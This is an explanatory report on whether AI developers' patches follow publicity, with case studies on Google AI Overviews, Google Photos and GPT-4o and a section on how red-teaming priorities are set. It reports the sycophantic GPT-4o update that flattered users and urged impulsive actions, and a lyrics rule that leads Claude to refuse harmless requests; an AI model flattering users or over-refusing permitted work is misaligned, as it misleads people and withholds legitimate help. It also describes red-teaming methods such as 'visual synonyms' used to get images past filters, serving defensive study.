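# Do AI safety fixes follow publicity? Patched failures and persistent errors on rare, high-stakes queries

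## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce likely continuations of what a user types. AI search products, such as the AI Overviews above Google's ordinary results, use a similar model to summarise web pages. Both sometimes give wrong or harmful answers. When one of those answers becomes a news story, the developer usually changes something. A recurring criticism is that developers mainly fix the failures that draw attention, while errors with serious consequences persist on the many questions that are each asked rarely, such as whether two uncommon drugs interact or how long a tenant in a particular county has to appeal an eviction.

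In August 2023, when Claude 2 and Google's Bard were the current chatbots, the linguist Emily Bender told the Associated Press that developers might tune their models to be right more often, but that failures would remain (O'Brien, *Tech experts are starting to doubt...*, 2023). Bender said these failures would probably occur where it is "harder for a person reading the text to notice", because the cases are more obscure. Bender was reasoning from how language models work and offered no measurements. The remark concerns what readers notice, and the later criticism adds that companies fix the failures somebody else has noticed.

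### How developers correct a released model

A patch is any change a developer makes to stop a known failure. Patches vary considerably in the range of failures they prevent.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. Staff train the model on ideal answers, then have it write its own, score those on signals such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and adjust the model towards higher-scoring answers. The adjustment changes the same internal numbers that produce every other answer, so its effects, good or bad, spread well beyond the examples. In April 2025, OpenAI combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The resulting version of GPT-4o flattered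 people, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions.

A filter is a separate program that blocks, replaces or adds to what goes into a model or comes out of it. A related kind of patch redirects the conversation. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending chats that showed signs of acute distress to a slower model that applies safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Both kinds of patch act only on what their detectors flag, and detectors have trouble with rare events. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If a test caught every case and wrongly flagged only 1% of healthy people, then among a million people it would flag all 100 patients and about 10,000 healthy people.

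An even narrower fix is to block a query, so that the product stops giving an AI answer to a listed question or class of questions. In January 2026, for example, Google removed its AI summaries for two exact questions about liver tests, which Gizmodo covered in *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews...* (2026).

Developers can also change a model's behavior without training by adding an instruction to its system prompt, a standing text placed ahead of every conversation with most chatbots. Such an instruction can be very broad, depending on its wording. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared successive prompts for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and found a long new passage against reproducing lyrics. It covers even a single chorus, a melody written out note by note, and lines that a user pastes in one at a time. Under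 the passage, the model must keep declining reworded requests for the rest of the conversation. The passage appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. Willison doubts that this was a coincidence, but that is an inference from the timing. A companion rule covers drawings of known characters, so a parent who asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog now gets a skateboarding axolotl. This could be seen as the rule working as written or as over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

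*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) proposes a similar method that puts a small prefix of learned numbers, rather than words, in front of the user's text. The prefix adds 0.003% to the size of the model, and the paper reports large reductions in toxic, biased and harmful output. The method needs a reasonably safe model to imitate, and the paper presents it as an interim fix between major releases.

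The last resort is to withdraw the update or feature, which also removes whatever it had improved. After an update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI changed the system prompt on the Sunday night after launch and began restoring the previous version on the Monday, which took about a day. Meta withdrew an Instagram AI feature in July 2026 after privacy complaints spread on social media, as Lacsina reported in *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash*. By the start of August, Stan (2026) had described such reversals as a pattern across the industry in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*.

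### Visibility, frequency and stakes

People who argue about patching often conflate three properties of a failure. Visibility is the attention the failure draws from the press, social media, regulators or courts, and a highly visible failure is called salient. Frequency is how often people ask the query that triggers it. Stakes are the harm a wrong answer can do to the person who relies on it. These properties vary separately, and there are everyday examples of nearly every combination.

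| Draws attention? | Asked often? | Harm if wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Grave | An update makes a chatbot endorse users' impulsive decisions |
| Yes | Yes | Slight | A chatbot keeps writing "genuinely" and "honestly" |
| Yes | No | Grave | A chatbot replies badly to someone planning suicide |
| Yes | No | Slight | A search summary recommends eating rocks |
| No | Yes | Grave | A chatbot gets a toddler's dose of a common painkiller slightly wrong |
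| No | Yes | Slight | A search summary gives the wrong closing time for a supermarket |
| No | No | Grave | A chatbot wrongly approves a combination of two uncommon drugs |

The criticism is forceful because it contrasts the answer about eating rocks with the answers about uncommon drugs. The rocks case is real. Google wrote in *AI Overviews*, a company post from May 2024, that practically no one had asked how many rocks to eat before screenshots of the answer went viral. The harm was slight because almost nobody would follow the advice. The wrong answer about a toddler's painkiller is as troubling as those about uncommon drugs, but it goes unreported because it looks right, not because the question is rare. Anyone who assumes that unnoticed errors occur only on rare questions will miss this case.

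In search, a few queries come up very often (the head), while a great many come up rarely but together make up a large share (the long tail). Google says that it has never seen fifteen percent of each day's searches before, and John Mueller of Google has said that AI search has not changed the figure, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search*. Many of those new searches must be new wordings of old questions, so a query can be unique even when its subject is common. Researchers often use "long tail" differently. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, use it for facts that seldom appear in the training text, and they warn that a fact which is rare on the general web may be foundational in a specialised field. Questions about a topic with little documentation can still come up every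 day in a clinic.

Conversations that make up a small share of use can still involve many people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had put the number of weekly users at 500 million that spring, and 0.15% of that is 750,000 people a week.

### Four claims inside the one

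The criticism contains at least four separate propositions, and each could be true while another is false:

1. Developers' attention follows visibility more than it follows frequency or stakes.
2. The patches that result are narrow.
3. Errors on rare queries persist.
4. Those errors do more total harm than the failures that developers patched.

Developers' own logs would provide the best test of the first part of the claim, that fixes follow publicity. A researcher could pair failures of similar frequency and harm, one covered by the press and one not, and compare how soon developers fixed each. The claim would be supported if they consistently fixed the publicised failures sooner. Equal speed would count against it, as would evidence that developers prioritised fixes by expected harm.

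Outsiders mostly have to rely on incident databases, which are poorly suited to the question. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found 163 reports of responses to 48 incidents. One incident had 28 of these reports, while 25 incidents had one each. The three incidents with far more responses than the rest had all caused public controversy, including one in which critics accused *Sports Illustrated* of running AI-generated articles under invented authors' names. This pattern suggests that visible incidents get more attention, but it doesn't show that they get more fixes, because many of the "responses" are reactions from other parties and the number of press reports rises with press coverage whether or not engineers fix anything. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied 9,705 entries from three databases, each represented by a single news article,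 so they had no unpublicised failures for comparison. They point out that retraining and engineering fixes usually stay in internal records, and they did not check whether any announced response took place or worked. Company documents can at least show the reasons companies give for their choices. OpenAI wrote that it began its mental-health work with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common and very serious emergencies, though publicity may still have put mental health on its agenda.

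The second claim is the easiest to test from outside. A tester needs variants of the publicised query that are reworded or slightly altered but call for the same skill or safe behaviour. The patch was narrow if the publicised query now gets a good answer but its variants do not, and broader if the variants improved about as much. A fair test also includes harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, because a patch that stops every variant may also wrongly refuse many harmless requests.

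Testing the third claim requires scores over time, with rare subjects counted separately from common ones, because an overall average can hide failures on rare subjects. Badhe and colleagues give the example of a medical-imaging system whose high accuracy conceals that it keeps missing one rare, aggressive cancer. Flat accuracy on rare subjects across several generations of models would support the claim, and a closing gap between rare and common subjects would count against it. If both improve but the gap stays, critics can correctly say that rare subjects still lag, and defenders can correctly say that accuracy on them has never been better. "Persist" therefore needs a definition before anyone looks at the scores.

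The fourth claim requires the most evidence. Estimating the total harm requires knowing how often people ask each kind of question, how often the answer is wrong, how many people act on it and what happens to them. Published figures seldom provide anything close to this. Google reported in 2024 that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview produced a violation of its content policies, which cover harmful or obscene material. A mistaken answer need not violate any policy, so the figure is of little use in estimating errors on the drug question. The claim would be supported if experts graded the errors and their consequences in a broad sample of real queries and found most of the expected harm outside the publicised types. The same study could instead find most of the harm within those types, which would count against the claim.

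The fourth claim also does not depend on the first. Even at a company that ranked its work perfectly by harm, errors on rare queries might outweigh the rest simply because there are so many kinds of rare queries. The cause would then be the difficulty of the task rather than publicity.

### The case for following publicity

Defenders of current practice can argue that visible failures are a reasonable sample. Common faults tend to surface early because more users encounter them and might post about them, and reporters have good reason to prefer stories in which somebody was harmed. Publicity would then be a rough but easily obtained estimate of frequency multiplied by stakes. The flattering version of GPT-4o fits this account. It was the default model of a product with hundreds of millions of users, and its flattery touched on mental health and risky behaviour, so fixing it should have taken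 priority over searching for errors about uncommon drugs.

A silly failure can also expose a general fault. Google says it does not "fix" queries one by one, and its list of changes partly supports this. From the answer about rocks and a few similar embarrassments, such as a tip to stick cheese to pizza with glue, its engineers concluded that the system handled satire, nonsense questions and forum jokes badly. They made more than a dozen changes, including limits on satirical sources and on user-written content in answers that could mislead, and tightened the rules for when health questions get a summary at all. The public had found failures that Google missed before launch, despite red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), samples of typical queries and a trial on live traffic. OpenAI, similarly, had not required new versions to pass through a test for sycophancy before launch.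 After the rollback it began adding one, and undertook to treat hallucination (invented facts), deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release. These are the companies' own accounts, and a list of broad changes does not establish broad effects, but they describe a plausible way for one viral screenshot to lead to better answers on questions that nobody has publicised.

Rare problems are not always neglected. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update made a 65% to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of its standards in conversations about suicide, psychosis and emotional dependence, which are rare but serious.

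Finally, answers to rare queries may improve without anyone targeting them, because each new model is better in general. In India in June 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered a question about hallucinations by guessing that people would no longer be talking about them in a year and a half or two. People still are, and OpenAI still reports on its progress in reducing them. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the new default model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. If repairs simply followed complaints, one might have expected the larger gain on the flagged conversations. But neither set isolates rare questions, and, as Bender pointed out, users can flag only the errors they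 notice. Both figures are also relative, and the announcement gives no starting rate. A 52.5% cut could mean a drop from ten false claims per hundred to just under five, or from one to just under a half.

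## Case reports: what companies changed after publicised failures

Companies keep private the logs that would settle whether fixes follow publicity, but outsiders can trace what went wrong in individual failures, who noticed, what the company did, and whether similar queries still fail. Few of these histories are complete, because companies announce fixes more readily than they describe them, and reporters seldom go back to check whether the problem persists. Cases that include such a check are the most useful.

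### A label that Google switched off

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". He posted a screenshot on Twitter, a Google engineer replied within hours, and the company apologised. As an immediate fix, Google stopped the app from applying the label to anything, and it promised better image recognition in the longer term.

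The "gorilla" label was still disabled years later. In January 2018, Wired loaded tens of thousands of animal pictures into Google's photo app. Searches found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp" or "monkey", and Google confirmed the block. The New York Times ran a smaller test in 2023, and the app still could not find gorillas. Google told the newspaper that the benefit of the label did not outweigh the risk of harm. Apple's photo app could not find gorillas either, perhaps because Apple had learned from Google's embarrassment.

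Google had blocked the label itself, so no photograph of anyone could bring the insult back, even one very different from Alciné's. But the retests cannot show whether the underlying recognition improved, because the block hides correct labels along with wrong ones. A picture label is also unusually easy to block because it is a single word. A bad medical answer can take many forms, so a company that wants to suppress one quickly will usually block the question instead. That block can miss some versions of the question, because people word it in many ways.

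### Glue on pizza

Google opened AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024, and within days users were sharing its answers about eating rocks and gluing cheese to pizza. Google said it dealt with such answers by improving its algorithms and by using an established process to remove individual responses that broke its policies. Most of its changes were general. Limits on satire and forum posts changed the sources the summaries drew on. Tighter rules for health, better detection of nonsense questions, and restrictions on queries where summaries had not proved helpful all made summaries appear less often. Showing fewer summaries can spare users a bad answer to a question nobody has publicised, but it does not make the product better at answering.

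Later checks on similar queries gave mixed results. In June 2024 the Verge reported that Google still answered a search for how much glue to put on pizza by recommending an eighth of a cup. The answer cited a journalist's article about making and eating the glue pizza, so coverage of the failure had become a source for repeating it. In April 2025 users discovered that they could invent a proverb, such as "you can't lick a badger twice", add the word "meaning", and get a confident explanation of it. Google had announced eleven months earlier that it had improved its detection of nonsense queries. The detector evidently missed an easy kind, though nobody outside Google knows how many others it stopped.

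To put the publicised errors in proportion, Google said it had found policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. Each distinct query counts once, however many people asked it, so in principle rare queries get the same weight as common ones. But the figure includes only the violations Google found, and the methods it mentions, user feedback and external reports, will miss answers that nobody recognised as bad. The figure also excludes mistakes that broke no policy. If 700 million distinct queries had produced a summary, Google's figure would mean fewer than 100 known violations, but if 1% of those summaries were wrong in ways that broke no policy, there would also be 7 million wrong answers. On accuracy, Google wrote only that its tests put AI Overviews on a par with featured snippets, an older search feature that quotes web pages, and gave no rate for either.

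Some of the screenshots in circulation were fake. Google said many were, including ones about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant. The company had an interest in saying so, but a count of viral failures would have included any fakes.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o update had reached all users by Friday 25 April 2025. Over the weekend, people posted examples of ChatGPT praising absurd business plans and applauding a decision to stop taking medication. By Monday, OpenAI was restoring the old version. Although most of the complaints were about this one irritating update, OpenAI also changed how it approves every update.

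In an account published a few days later, OpenAI reported that some of its expert testers had said before launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company launched anyway because results from its standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. It later called this the wrong decision. Besides adding a test for sycophancy, it promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could in future block a launch even when such results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on checks, invite some users to try versions early, and announce small updates that it might previously have released without comment.

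Outsiders can't easily tell whether those rules have stopped any release, but OpenAI's own measures show that flattery declined. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. Its system card (the report a developer publishes on a new model's testing and safety) lists a score of 0.052 on an internal sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o, where lower is better. Early measurements on real conversations showed sycophantic replies down by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Many users then complained that they missed GPT-4o's warmth, and within days OpenAI restored paying customers' access to it. In under four months, public attention had pushed OpenAI to reduce flattery and then to bring back the more flattering model.

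### Health answers in January 2026

On 2 January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation of AI Overviews on health. Search Engine Journal reported that the newspaper had run a range of queries and asked health organisations to review the answers. One summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and warned that a patient who followed it might not be well enough for treatment. Stephen Buckley of Mind, a mental health charity, found "very dangerous advice" in some summaries on psychosis and eating disorders. The Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, objected to a summary that wrongly described a test as detecting cancer. A search for the normal range for liver blood tests returned a long list of numbers that did not account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality.

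By Sunday 11 January, Google had removed the summaries for two queries, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". The Guardian then tried "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", which use the usual abbreviation for liver function test, and still got summaries. Several hours after the newspaper reported this, TechCrunch tried the variants and found no summaries, according to TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026). Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode, its conversational search, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*. In several instances the top result was the Guardian's own article. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reported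 on Monday that rewording the queries still brought the summaries back, but its example came from the Guardian's earlier check.

TechCrunch's check may mean that the repair was broader than it first looked. Google may have widened the block to cover the whole subject, or the wider change may have taken a few hours to reach every server. But the Guardian had already publicised the two variants TechCrunch tried, so Google could instead have added them to a list. Telling these explanations apart would have required trying wordings that no newspaper had mentioned, such as a question about one particular enzyme reading. The Eve Appeal also found that the summary changed each time it repeated the same search, according to the Patient Information Forum, a British membership body for people who produce health information. A single search is therefore weak evidence that Google has blocked a summary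 or fixed an answer.

Google disputed much of the criticism. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's clinicians had gone through the examples and judged many of the answers "not inaccurate", with reputable sites backing them up. The British Liver Trust complained that the first summary was accurate only for adult men, and that some people with serious liver disease have normal results and might skip a follow-up appointment after reading it. The two sides may have been judging different things, since a summary can match its sources and still mislead readers. Google partly conceded this when it said it works on broad improvements where summaries "miss some context".

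But if Google's clinicians had approved the liver answers, the removal fits the criticism of patching fairly well, because Google would have withdrawn answers that its own reviewers thought sound. Google does not comment on individual removals, so outsiders cannot check whether the clinicians had approved these answers.

### The same query, months earlier

Google had been told about the liver query before the Guardian raised it. In March 2025, 70 organisations from across the British health sector met online to discuss AI Overviews, and the examples they collected appear in the Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*. The British Liver Trust's entry concerns "What is the normal range for liver blood tests", the exact query that Google later blocked. According to the entry, the summary cited three American sources and one Indian one, and results could differ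 from what British doctors consider normal by up to a factor of ten. Pancreatic Cancer UK's entry describes the diet advice, and Mind's describes bad answers to people with psychosis and eating disorders.

The Patient Information Forum says it presented this report to Google in July 2025, while The Pharma Letter's *AI models providing health information must operate within a regulatory framework* gives the date as May. On either date, Google had had the complaint for about six months or more when the Guardian found the liver summary still appearing. The summary was gone within nine days of the newspaper publishing its findings.

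This is probably about as close to a controlled comparison as case reports get, because the company, the query and the complaint were the same and the main difference was coverage in a national newspaper. It strongly suggests that publicity sped up this repair. But this is a single query, and there were other differences. The charities had asked for a lot, including that Google suspend AI summaries on health topics in the UK until it resolved the safety problems. Responding to the newspaper's handful of screenshots took much less work. Google may also have been working on health answers throughout the autumn and used the removal as a stopgap.

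OpenAI's testers had likewise warned about GPT-4o before any user did. In both cases the company already had the information, and publicity seems to have changed how urgently it acted.

The charities' report also contains errors that never became prominent in the news. One summary said the Lullaby Trust, which campaigns for safer infant sleep, had collaborated on a baby bed with a company whose products go against the charity's advice. The Trust has never worked with that company and suspects the AI invented the link. Another summary suggested that injuries might promote sarcoma, a type of cancer, though there is no clinical evidence for this. A third misdescribed the relation between two forms of multiple sclerosis that have different treatments. The MS Society corrected that summary by publishing a web page that answered the exact question. It had found the error by chance, and the report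 notes that hard-pressed charities can't keep correcting Google's answers this way.

### The answers that stayed

The January removals covered the liver queries. Other answers that the charities had criticised stayed up, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. eWeek's *Google Scales Back AI Search Summaries Following Health Risk Backlash* (2026) also reported that bad cancer and mental health answers were still appearing on 12 January, though it cited an analysis from the week before.

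Nobody appears to have published a retest of the pancreatic cancer query. In August 2026 the charity that had complained about the diet answer issued general advice. *AI, social media and misinformation* (Morgan, 2026) warns that AI answers may be wrong, out of context or unsuited to British patients, but it doesn't mention whether the diet answer has changed.

The evidence on mental health is better. After the Guardian's investigation, Rosie Weatherley of Mind gave a team of the charity's information experts 20 minutes to search the way people with mental health problems tend to. According to the Patient Information Forum's *Mind charity launches first global inquiry into AI and mental health*, within two minutes Google had told one of them that starvation was healthy and another that her imagined stalker was real. Both answers closely resemble failures that Mind documented in 2025, when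 searches such as "I'm being spied on" produced advice about identifying the spy, and a summary recommended eating a single 500-calorie meal on some days. The staff chose queries they expected to be risky, and the published account does not give the number of searches that went well, so the exercise does not show how common such answers are. Even so, the staff easily reproduced two kinds of failure that had been reported to Google and then covered in a national newspaper.

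Publicity was not enough to get every failure fixed. Google may have acted where doing so was easy and had little downside. A question about a normal range is easy to recognise, and a user who gets ordinary search results instead of an AI Overview loses little. Questions about delusions and eating disorders have no standard wording, and the safe answer depends on who is asking. Google defended its handling of sensitive subjects by saying that AI Overviews tell people when to seek expert advice or verify what they read. Gregory reported in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that no such warning appeared when users were first shown medical advice.

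Google still shows AI summaries for many health searches. In March and April 2026, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026) entered 55,393 trending searches and got a summary for 74 of the 278 about health, or 26.6%. The rate for politics was 7.5%, so Google seems to hold back on some sensitive subjects, under rules it does not publish. Trending searches are mostly short phrases, but Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026) submitted 3,610 full health questions in September 2026 and got a summary for 96.4% of them. Some of the answers contained harmful claims that doctors had listed as ones to avoid.

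A removal that follows bad press may have another cause. Google later dropped "What People Suggest", a search feature that offered health tips from strangers. The Patient Information Forum reported this alongside the Guardian's investigation, but Google said the removal was part of a broader simplification of the search page and denied that it had anything to do with safety or quality. Bad press and simplification are both plausible explanations, and we can't tell from the timing which is correct.

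### Later cases from 2026

Courts can also force companies to attend to a failure. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). Liability gives a company a reason to correct errors that no newspaper has reported, but only if someone discovers the error and has the means to sue. A patient who follows bad advice may never discover the error or have the means to sue over it.

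In July, Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for children, published a much larger test than the Guardian's. It ran more than 2,600 interactions with AI Overviews and AI Mode, using accounts for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old, according to its report, *Google Search*. Both features gave instructions for making deepfakes that a bully could use, and both treated forum posts and medical institutions as comparable sources, as described in Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026). The nonprofit rated them an "unacceptable risk" for children. Google disputed the findings within hours, in a statement added as an update to Bonggolto's *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (2026). The first day's coverage mentioned no fix.

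Meta, by contrast, responded to complaints about an Instagram AI feature in the same month by withdrawing it. The difference probably has less to do with the quality of the evidence than with what each company would have had to give up. Meta could drop one new feature, whereas Google has built its summaries into the product that most of its users come for. Common Sense Media's complaint also covered whole classes of behaviour, so Google could not have satisfied it by blocking a short list of queries.

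There is also some evidence on the kinds of errors that rarely make the news. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* put the same 61 questions to ChatGPT in 2024 and again in 2026, after OpenAI had replaced the model. Eight of the 2024 answers contained clinically relevant inaccuracies. By 2026, four of these were fully correct, three had improved but were still misleading, and one was still partly wrong and misleading. No answer that had been fully accurate got worse. This is weak evidence, because if answers were equally likely to get better or worse, four changes would all go the same way one time in eight (the study's P value of 0.125). But half of the inaccurate answers were corrected, apparently without press coverage, and newer models are the most likely reason.

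### Missing failures and missing denominators

These cases are all known because the press reported them, so they cannot show how often companies fix errors that get no publicity. Suppose a company learns of 1,000 serious errors in a year, of which 20 reach the press. If it fixes 15 of those 20 and 700 of the other 980, the repair rates are 75% and 71%, and publicity has made almost no difference. If it instead fixes only 98 of the 980, or 10%, publicity has made a large difference. A collection of press reports would look the same in both scenarios, with 15 errors fixed and five not, because it would leave out the unpublicised repairs.

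Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that this gap is built into the way people now get health advice. When an AI answer harms someone, no record exists outside the platform, users have no way to report the harm, and independent researchers can't measure the consequences. In a survey by the Patient Information Forum, nearly half of the responding member organisations reported misinformation in AI Overviews, and nearly one in ten had evidence that it had affected their users. This suggests there are many more cases than newspapers have covered. Because the survey counts organisations, it doesn't show how many people saw a wrong answer or acted on it.

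Incident databases hold thousands of entries, but most draw on the same news reports, so they share the bias towards publicised failures. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the health summaries, *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), explains its classification by citing what "the article" describes. The entry is dated 2 January 2026, the day the Guardian published its report. Google's response time is nine days if measured from that date, but at least six months if measured from the charities' presentation. The bias therefore affects which failures get into the database and can also make companies look quicker to respond than they were.

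Reporters' choices about what to follow up distort the record in both directions. The Guardian rechecked the liver queries and found a removal, while Wired and the New York Times rechecked the gorilla case and found no change. Both findings made stories. A failure that the company had quietly and properly repaired would have given reporters less to write about.

The charities' report lists errors that experts identified before the press did, and Google received them together. Newspapers later publicised some of them, such as the liver ranges and the diet advice, while the ones about sarcoma, Lyme disease and infant sleep got far less attention. Someone could retest all of them, with several wordings and many repetitions of each, and compare the two groups. The comparison would include failures that never made the headlines, but the list is short and the Guardian probably chose the most alarming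 examples, so the result would be suggestive at best.

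## Interviews and documents: how testing priorities are chosen

Either testers missed the failures in the case reports, or managers overruled the testers. Testers mostly find the errors they look for, and other errors usually come to light only if a user notices them. If companies test for errors that have embarrassed them, or might, publicity may affect which errors they learn about, long before anyone writes a patch. OpenAI and Microsoft have described how they choose what to test, and researchers have interviewed some of the people who do this work.

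### How a red-teaming campaign is scoped

OpenAI organises red teaming into campaigns, each aimed at one model, product or area of concern. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), planning starts with a list of subjects to test. Staff consider where early results suggest the model has gained new abilities, which kinds of content have caused policy problems before, and how people will probably use the product. Ideally, they also write down what harm they expect for each subject, who would cause it and who would suffer it. Internal teams usually choose subjects first because they see the early results first, and outside experts can then add to the list.

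The list of priorities largely determines who does the testing. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, which generates images, it put more weight on misleading pictures and bias. A specialist in network security is unlikely to notice a wrong drug dose, so if staff leave a subject off the list, there may be no tester competent to examine it.

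OpenAI then decides which version the testers will get. An early version without safeguards shows what the underlying model can do, but the findings may be obsolete by launch. A nearly finished version shows whether the safeguards work. Only the released product fully matches what users see, but by then they are already encountering its mistakes. Testers also get instructions, which may let them explore freely or tell them which harms to test for. They record each prompt and output, the type of problem, and how serious they think it is and why.

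Finally, OpenAI turns some findings into automated tests that it can rerun on later models. A subject that nobody explored produces no examples to build a test from, so the original list of subjects continues to affect what is tested. Testing campaigns can also lead to repairs without any public complaint. Testers of an early DALL-E system got sexual images past its defences with "visual synonyms", innocent descriptions of things that look like forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before release.

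Ahmad and colleagues do not list publicity as a consideration. It could still influence priorities through the record of past policy problems, some of which users and journalists presumably reported. But Ahmad and colleagues do not say how much weight staff give each consideration, and their account comes from a company with reason to present its process as orderly.

Microsoft's red team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) advise testers to start with the harm a product could do where people will actually use it, then work backwards to the ways it might happen, rather than start with a method of attack. The same language model might help someone write a story or summarise patients' records, and the second use is riskier. A team that followed this advice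 strictly would check summaries of unusual medical histories before it checked for silly answers, even if the silly answers had received more publicity.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also think the field overlooks ordinary users. They write that a user getting harmful content by accident is probably worse than an attacker extracting it on purpose, yet most safety research assumes an attacker. Their team has talked to chatbots while posing as people in distress. It has also given an image generator prompts about secretaries and bosses, 50 times each, and counted the men and women in the pictures.

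The need for expert graders may explain part of the neglect. Language models work well for grading answers for hate speech or explicit sexual content, but the team finds them less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, where it has to call on experts. A model can therefore check ten thousand answers for slurs, while checking ten thousand answers about drug combinations would take a great deal of a pharmacist's time. A company could neglect the drug questions for that reason alone, even if publicity had no influence on its priorities.

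Microsoft's red team only identifies risks and leaves the fixes to product teams, so we can't infer from its choice of tests which faults the company later repaired.

### What red teamers say about their priorities

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to make a model misbehave. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the study is a better guide to how people make public test sets than to decisions inside companies.

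Some participants became interested because of what users were posting. One saw Reddit users share detailed answers about robbery from ChatGPT. Another watched an online community discuss how to "tame" a chatbot. Others mentioned the European Union's AI Act, a competition or technical curiosity. One participant's data consisted mostly of requests for illegal advice, because these seemed more serious to the participant than false news about celebrities.

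Convenience seems to have mattered at least as much as controversy. Ten of the 22 participants reused existing datasets, some because few others were available or because using the same one allowed a fair comparison with earlier papers. Reusing a dataset also means adopting its creators' idea of what counts as harm. One participant found that a well-known set of more than 100 harmful actions consisted largely of rewordings of the same ones. Nineteen of the 22 tested only single messages rather than conversations, and none had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science. These practices make it unlikely that a test set will include a dangerous answer about an uncommon drug.

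Alvarado Garcia and colleagues write that red teaming tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, that matter for regulatory compliance, or that "reflect high-profile public controversies". This claim comes from their discussion of earlier work, not from the red teamers they interviewed. The interviews support the points about measurement and regulation better than the one about controversy.

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) gets closer to commercial practice. Its 17 interviewees in China included company red teamers, contractors, engineers, a product manager and five university researchers. In eleven accounts, testing began only after developers had built the software, and in four it came just before release. A serious finding at that point means redesign and delay, so managers have a reason not to want one. One contractor recalled a boss hinting, on the fifth day of a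 test, that the red team should let the defenders win.

Another contractor had tested AI weather software. Leaders at first thought that the fake disaster reports his team produced might attract traffic on social media. The team also found a way to pause the system's sensors, and the leaders eventually became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that companies which test only what they have already built miss much of the purpose of red teaming, because a red team should challenge a design before anyone commits to it. The paper offers an argument rather than data, but these accounts are consistent with it.

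Regulation led some testers to rely on a fixed list. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot worked from four or five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by official agencies and by firms that monitor online opinion. An engineer at an e-commerce company said regulators were unlikely to single the company out, so in AI safety "we'll aim to be the second least" compliant. A company that reasons this way responds to the risk of getting into trouble, and a rare wrong answer that no official will see adds very little to that risk.

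The expert who worked from the official list also recalled a manager telling testers to use their imaginations, because engineers would already have fixed any attack that worked and was documented online. This is the closest the interviews come to the claim that fixes follow publicity. The manager may have been right, but that was an assumption, reported secondhand, and it steered testers away from checking whether the known attacks still worked.

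Ren and colleagues infer that organisational habits, such as doing the minimum regulators require, keep red teams from finding subtle harms to vulnerable users. The interviewees gave vague and varied answers about whom they were protecting, and few had drawn on research with real users. Some of these pressures may be particular to China, where the government helps compile the keyword lists.

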